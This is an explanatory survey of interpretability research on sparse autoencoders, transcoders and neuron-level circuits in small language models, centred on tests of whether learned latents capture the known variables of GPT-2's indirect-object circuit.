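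Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to sparse latents in GPT-2 Small, using sentences from a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Some of the links it found were plausible, such as one from a latent for words ending in "-self" to a later latent for "himself". But it also linked a latent for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to one for "-self" words in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occurred together in the sentences. One could test the link by removing the hunger latent and seeing whether the "-self" latent changes.

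## Testing whether features hold the variables of a known circuit

A method can rank the right heads first even if the latents inside those heads don't match anything the heads compute. We can check whether the latents match in the indirect object task, because Wang and colleagues worked out what information each class of head passes on. Makelov and colleagues used those findings to test sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of the circuit's heads in GPT-2 Small.

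### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov and colleagues describe each prompt by three variables: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S), and the order in which the two names first appear. The 216 names and two orders give 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 combinations.

They then built a supervised dictionary, which has one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for "IO is John", for example, is the average activation over prompts in which John is the indirect object, minus the average over all prompts. If ā is the overall average, the reconstruction of an activation a is:

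â = ā + u_IO + u_S + u_order

Suppose a head's average output is (1, 1), its average when the indirect object is John is (3, 1), and its average when the indirect object comes first is (1, 2). Subtracting the overall average gives the vectors (2, 0) for "IO is John" and (0, 1) for "IO comes first". If we leave out the subject, the reconstruction for a prompt with both properties is (3, 2). To edit the order, we subtract (0, 1) and add the vector for the other order, which is (0, −1) if the two orders are equally common. This gives (3, 0) and leaves the part that represents John unchanged.

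Simple averages work here because the three variables vary independently. If John usually came first, the vector for John would include part of the effect of name order. In such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

The choice of variables also matters. Describing each prompt by its first, second and third names worked less well, even though those names determine which one repeats. This is probably because a sum of one vector per name cannot express whether two names match.

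The supervised vectors also revealed a detail missing from the original circuit. An attention score depends on the dot product of a query and a key, so if both are sums of vectors, the score splits into one term for each pair. Most of these terms were close to zero. In name mover head 10.0, the exceptions included the subject-subject and order-order terms, which the circuit predicts. There was also a negative term between matching indirect objects, so the head reduces its attention to both names and uses their order to tell them apart. The information about the indirect object comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, one layer earlier.

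### Are the reconstructions enough?

A dictionary's reconstructions are sufficient if the model can still do the task when â replaces a. They are necessary if removing them does as much damage as removing everything specific to the prompt. To test necessity, Makelov and colleagues replaced each activation with:

a' = ā + (a − â)

This keeps the average and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. They compared the resulting logit difference (LD) with that from mean ablation, which keeps only ā:

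necessity = 1 − |LD_mean − LD_removed| / |LD_mean − LD_clean|

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.3, mean ablation lowers it to 0.3, and removing the reconstruction lowers it to 0.9. The necessity score is then 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. The model could still use some task information that the dictionary missed.

The supervised dictionary did well on both measures with only three vectors per activation. Makelov and colleagues compared it with two kinds of L1 autoencoder, one with 1,024 latents trained on 20,000 IOI prompts and one with 8,192 latents trained on 250 million activations from web text. The IOI dictionaries were clearly worse than the supervised one but still usable, and the web dictionaries were worse still.

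This result may not apply to every dictionary trained on web text. In the dictionaries tested, between 20% and 90% of the latents were dead, depending on the site, and the researchers did not tune those dictionaries thoroughly. Later designs have far fewer dead latents, so the comparison is worth repeating with them.

### How many latents must change?

Good reconstructions do not show that the dictionary separates the three variables. To test that, Makelov and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differ in one variable, such as the order, and tried to turn the first prompt's activation, a₁, into the second's, a₂. They could remove latents active on the first prompt and add latents active on the second, up to a total of k. If αᵢ and βᵢ are the latents' strengths on the two prompts and uᵢ their directions, the task is to choose a set R to remove and a set A to add that minimise:

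‖a₁ − Σ_R αᵢuᵢ + Σ_A βᵢuᵢ − a₂‖

Finding the best sets is intractable in general, so they used a greedy search. The search doesn't depend on what the latents mean and can pick different ones for each prompt. They then checked how often the model made the same prediction as when they patched in a₂ itself.

An edit could succeed simply by replacing almost the whole activation, so they also measured its size. Each latent's weight is its share of the reconstruction:

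weight(i) = zᵢuᵢ · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

Here zᵢ is the latent's strength and b is the decoder's offset. If two latents contribute (2, 0) and (0, 1), their weights are 4/5 and 1/5. Removing only the second latent is a small edit, while removing both discards everything the latents represent.

Replacing one supervised dictionary vector with another matched the true patch in more than 80% of cases for the indirect object and the order. The IOI dictionaries could be used to change the order with two to six latents, and the indirect object to a small extent, but their most successful edits were larger than the supervised ones. Results for the subject were mostly unclear. Patching in a different subject seldom changed the model's prediction, so making no edit already scored well.

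With the web dictionaries, an edit often had to change 32 or more latents before it had a noticeable effect. Most of these dictionaries used only 2 to 12 latents per activation on web text, so an edit of that size can replace nearly all the active latents. The weight removed was often close to 1.

Makelov and colleagues also trained IOI dictionaries with frozen random directions. These gave about as much control over the task as the web dictionaries, but much less than ordinary IOI dictionaries, so training on IOI prompts had produced useful directions.

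### Do the descriptions fit what the latents do?

Makelov and colleagues labelled each latent by comparing the prompts that activated it with a list of possible descriptions. The descriptions included single values such as "IO is John", combinations such as "S is Mary and comes first", and groups of up to ten names, or 30 for the web dictionaries. Each latent got the description with the highest F1 score. At a score of 0.8, precision and recall are both at least 0.67.

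Both kinds of dictionary had many latents with good descriptions, and the descriptions matched the known roles of the heads. For instance, latents for the repeated name appeared in the duplicate token heads, and latents for the indirect object appeared in the outputs of the name movers. Head 7.3 was the only one with many latents for the gender usually associated with a name.

The researchers then tested whether the labelled latents accounted for the model's performance. In the IOI dictionaries, keeping only latents with an F1 score of at least 0.6 preserved much of that performance, and removing them caused much of the loss that mean ablation causes. Edits using only the best-labelled latents for a variable worked almost as well as unrestricted edits.

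In the web dictionaries, edits guided by the labels again needed many latents. Even when a latent's description is accurate, changing that latent may not change the variable, because other latents in the dictionary may also represent it.

Some labels were also too narrow. One latent seemed to indicate that the indirect object's name began with "E". On web text, it was active just before words of any kind that began with "E", especially when such words had appeared earlier. The head may therefore be copying earlier words in general, with names as a special case.

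### Occlusion

The queries of head 10.0 contain information about both names, and ablating the part for either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the IOI dictionaries had a latent for almost every indirect object and for very few subjects, a phenomenon Makelov and colleagues call occlusion.

Training on more data than there are possible prompts, using up to 8,192 latents, and varying the sparsity penalty by a factor of 100 did not solve the problem. No dictionary had latents for more than 22 of the 216 subjects, even though a latent needed an F1 score of only 0.5 to count.

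In the supervised dictionary, the vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer than those for the subjects. The researchers suspected that this difference was the cause, so they shortened the longer ones inside the activations:

a_α = a − α u_IO

As α rose from 0 to 1, newly trained autoencoders had fewer latents for indirect objects and more for subjects. This is good evidence that the stronger variable was crowding out the weaker one.

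A toy model tests whether a difference in length alone is enough to produce the gap. Each artificial activation is the sum of two random vectors, one from a longer set and one from a shorter set, with average lengths copied from the real ones. Autoencoders easily learned a latent for each of the longer vectors and had more trouble with the shorter ones at a strict F1 threshold of 0.9, but the difference disappeared at lower thresholds. In GPT-2 the gap was large even at 0.5, so something besides length probably contributes to it.

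### Over-splitting

Order has only two values, so two latents should be enough to represent it. But in the queries of head 10.0, the IOI dictionaries typically split it across ten or more latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts that had the same order but nothing else obvious in common. Unlike most of the narrower latents that ordinary feature splitting produces, these had no clear meaning.

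Overfitting does not fully explain this, because autoencoders trained from different starting points or on different prompts divided the order more similarly than expected by chance.

The toy model for over-splitting has two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Their centres are at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2, and the points vary around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The researchers compared an autoencoder with one latent per cluster to one with 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from the same distribution as the points. The larger autoencoder had a lower loss at every sparsity penalty they compared, even though a simple rule can assign more than 95% of points to the right cluster. They estimated the loss directly from the distribution, so more training data would not remove this advantage.

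This is probably because the centre accounts for only 4 of a point's average squared length of 104. Extra latents can reconstruct some of the remaining variation, so they lower the training loss even though they make the two clusters harder to recognise.

Both problems affect head 10.0. The dictionary for its queries has mainly latents for the names of indirect objects, few for subjects, and no clear latent for the order of the two names, which the head mainly uses to tell them apart.

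### Does the yardstick favour human categories?

One objection to this test is that people chose the three variables, and the model may divide the same information differently. It might represent a name with one vector for gender and a smaller one for the individual name. Or every name might belong to two overlapping groups, with a vector for each group. Either dictionary would look quite different from the supervised one but could still be faithful to the model.

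Makelov and colleagues designed the tests partly to allow for this. The reconstruction test doesn't use the variables when it scores an autoencoder. The editing test counts how many latents must change, whether or not they resemble the supervised vectors, so the gender dictionary would need only two changes per name instead of one. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the human categories matter in their own right, because people who want to control a model will want to change things like who receives the bottle.

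This answers much of the objection for IOI, where earlier patching experiments had shown that the model uses these variables. The editing test still depends on the choice of variables, though, because each pair of prompts differs in one of the three. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, a dictionary might fail the test because the researcher chose the wrong variables.

The study also covers only one task and one model. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied a similar idea more widely. They combined a vector for each word with a vector for its role, so that "chef" as subject and "chef" as object share a word vector. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the combined vectors explained more than 60% of the variance in each of three language models. Sparse autoencoders they constructed from these vectors performed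 about as well as trained ones.

### Circuits made of latents

So far the parts of the circuit have been heads, and latents have described what the heads carry. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the latents themselves as the parts. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, with a reconstruction error of 1% to 15% of the variance. Because the latents and this error add up exactly to the original activation, they could treat every latent and every error as a node without changing what the model does. They estimated each node's effect from gradients averaged over ten points between two contrasting prompts, and kept the nodes with the largest effects.

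One test used subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should choose "does" over "do". Circuits made of autoencoder latents accounted for most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few latents destroyed the performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

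These figures include the error nodes, each of which can contain many features. Performance fell severely when the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream, and less when they removed the errors for attention and MLP outputs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a forum post about later circuits of this kind, also notes that error nodes can account for much of the causal influence, especially on rare or complex prompts.

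The circuit that Marks and colleagues explained in detail makes sense. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that follows it, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. But the circuit has only 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it leaves out most of what the model does on these sentences.

A practical test gives stronger evidence that the labels are useful. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it was right 61.9% of the time. After a person removed the latents that seemed irrelevant to profession, accuracy rose to 88.5%, even though the classifier had never been trained on balanced data.

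### Transcoders and the greater-than circuit

In a circuit of ordinary latents, the connection between two latents on either side of an MLP block depends on the prompt, because the block is nonlinear. A connection measured on one sentence may be absent on the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the blocks with transcoders, which they trained to minimise:

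L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The direct contribution of latent i to latent j in a later transcoder, at the same token, is then:

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes, and eⱼ contains the encoder weights of latent j. Only the strength zᵢ depends on the prompt. If the dot product of dᵢ and eⱼ is 0.5 and latent i has a strength of 3, latent i contributes 1.5 to the input of latent j. If the dot product is 0, latent i never contributes directly.

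Dunefsky and colleagues tested how informative these connections are by trying to work out what random latents in GPT-2 Small respond to without reading any text that activated them. One latent had connections from earlier latents for opening brackets, surnames, years and semicolons. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activated it confirmed this.

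They then applied the method to the greater-than task. It gave high scores to latents in MLP block 10 that received information through head 9.1, in agreement with the circuit Hanna and colleagues had published. The most variable latents each responded to start years in a certain range and raised the probability of later years. This describes what the block does more simply than a list of neurons would.

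To compare the two, they kept only the k most variable latents or neurons in the block and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved more of the model's performance than the neurons did. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance because it raised the probability of all years equally. Without that latent, a handful of others recovered most, but not all, of the performance.

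The comparison is helpful, but a unit that varies a lot doesn't necessarily affect the answer much, so choosing neurons by their effect might have made them look better. The method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can trace what head 9.1 copies from the start year but can't explain why the head attends there.

### Are latents better than neurons?

Later work has weakened the case for latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies compared latents with the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues' "neurons" for an MLP block were the coordinates of its output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's actual neurons. The nonlinear function acts on the actual neurons one at a time, so they are more likely to have separate roles.

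Arora and colleagues repeated the subject–verb test on Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates. A better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder latents. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's performance.

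They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, which formed groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the descriptions. In most of their 50 questions, adjusting one neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state. But they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and acknowledge that the full circuits are still too large to interpret easily.

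Neurons also have no reconstruction error and need no extra training. However, Llama's MLP blocks have a newer design that may encourage sparse neurons, so the result may not hold for GPT-2 Small.

The circuits that Li and Subramani found in Gemma-2-2B support the same conclusion. On all six tasks, ablating the latents did about as much damage as ablating the neurons.

When the variable is known, supervised directions locate it better than autoencoder latents or the activation's original coordinates. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for locating a task's variables. The best was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activation from labelled pairs of prompts. It chooses directions so that swapping the activation's values along them between prompts changes the output as expected. Autoencoder latents were no better than the original coordinates.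 *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that, in a follow-up competition, methods that first transform the activation with a nonlinear function brought substantial improvements.

These results fit Makelov and colleagues' experiments, in which labels also gave the most precise control. However, a method that selects directions by their effect on the output is more prone to the patching illusion, so its results also need testing on the model's normal computation.

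### A comparable test for quantised codes

The supervised dictionary is close to a quantised autoencoder. Makelov and colleagues point out that its vectors, like Tamkin and colleagues' codes, don't vary in strength. In effect it has three codebooks, with 216 codes for the indirect object, 216 for the subject and two for the order. Those 434 vectors can describe all 92,880 combinations, so discrete codes can represent the IOI variables well. We don't know whether an autoencoder would learn such codes without labels.

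A bottleneck with one code per activation could not pass the editing test. Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary with a separate vector for every combination of values as the worst case, because changing one variable means replacing the whole vector. A fair test would therefore use several codes for each head's output, recorded at the position where the head acts.

We would first replace the outputs with their decoded codes and measure sufficiency and necessity as before. For the editing test, we would take two prompts that differ only in the order and swap as few codes as possible between them. A good result would be one or two swaps that reverse the order signal and leave the names unchanged. We should do this with and without the reconstruction error. Finally, we would calculate an F1 score for every pair of code and variable, then check whether the codes labelled "order" are the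 ones that change the order signal when swapped.

The supervised dictionary would show what is achievable, and comparing the trained codebook with one made of randomly chosen activations would show how much training had added. Occlusion is a particular risk with a small codebook.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this full set of tests on quantised codes. O'Neill patched whole attention blocks, and O'Neill and Bui ablated whole heads, so neither experiment tested what an individual code represents. Tamkin and colleagues came closest by swapping state codes, but each code stood for a complete state, so the experiment didn't test whether codes can separate several variables in one activation.
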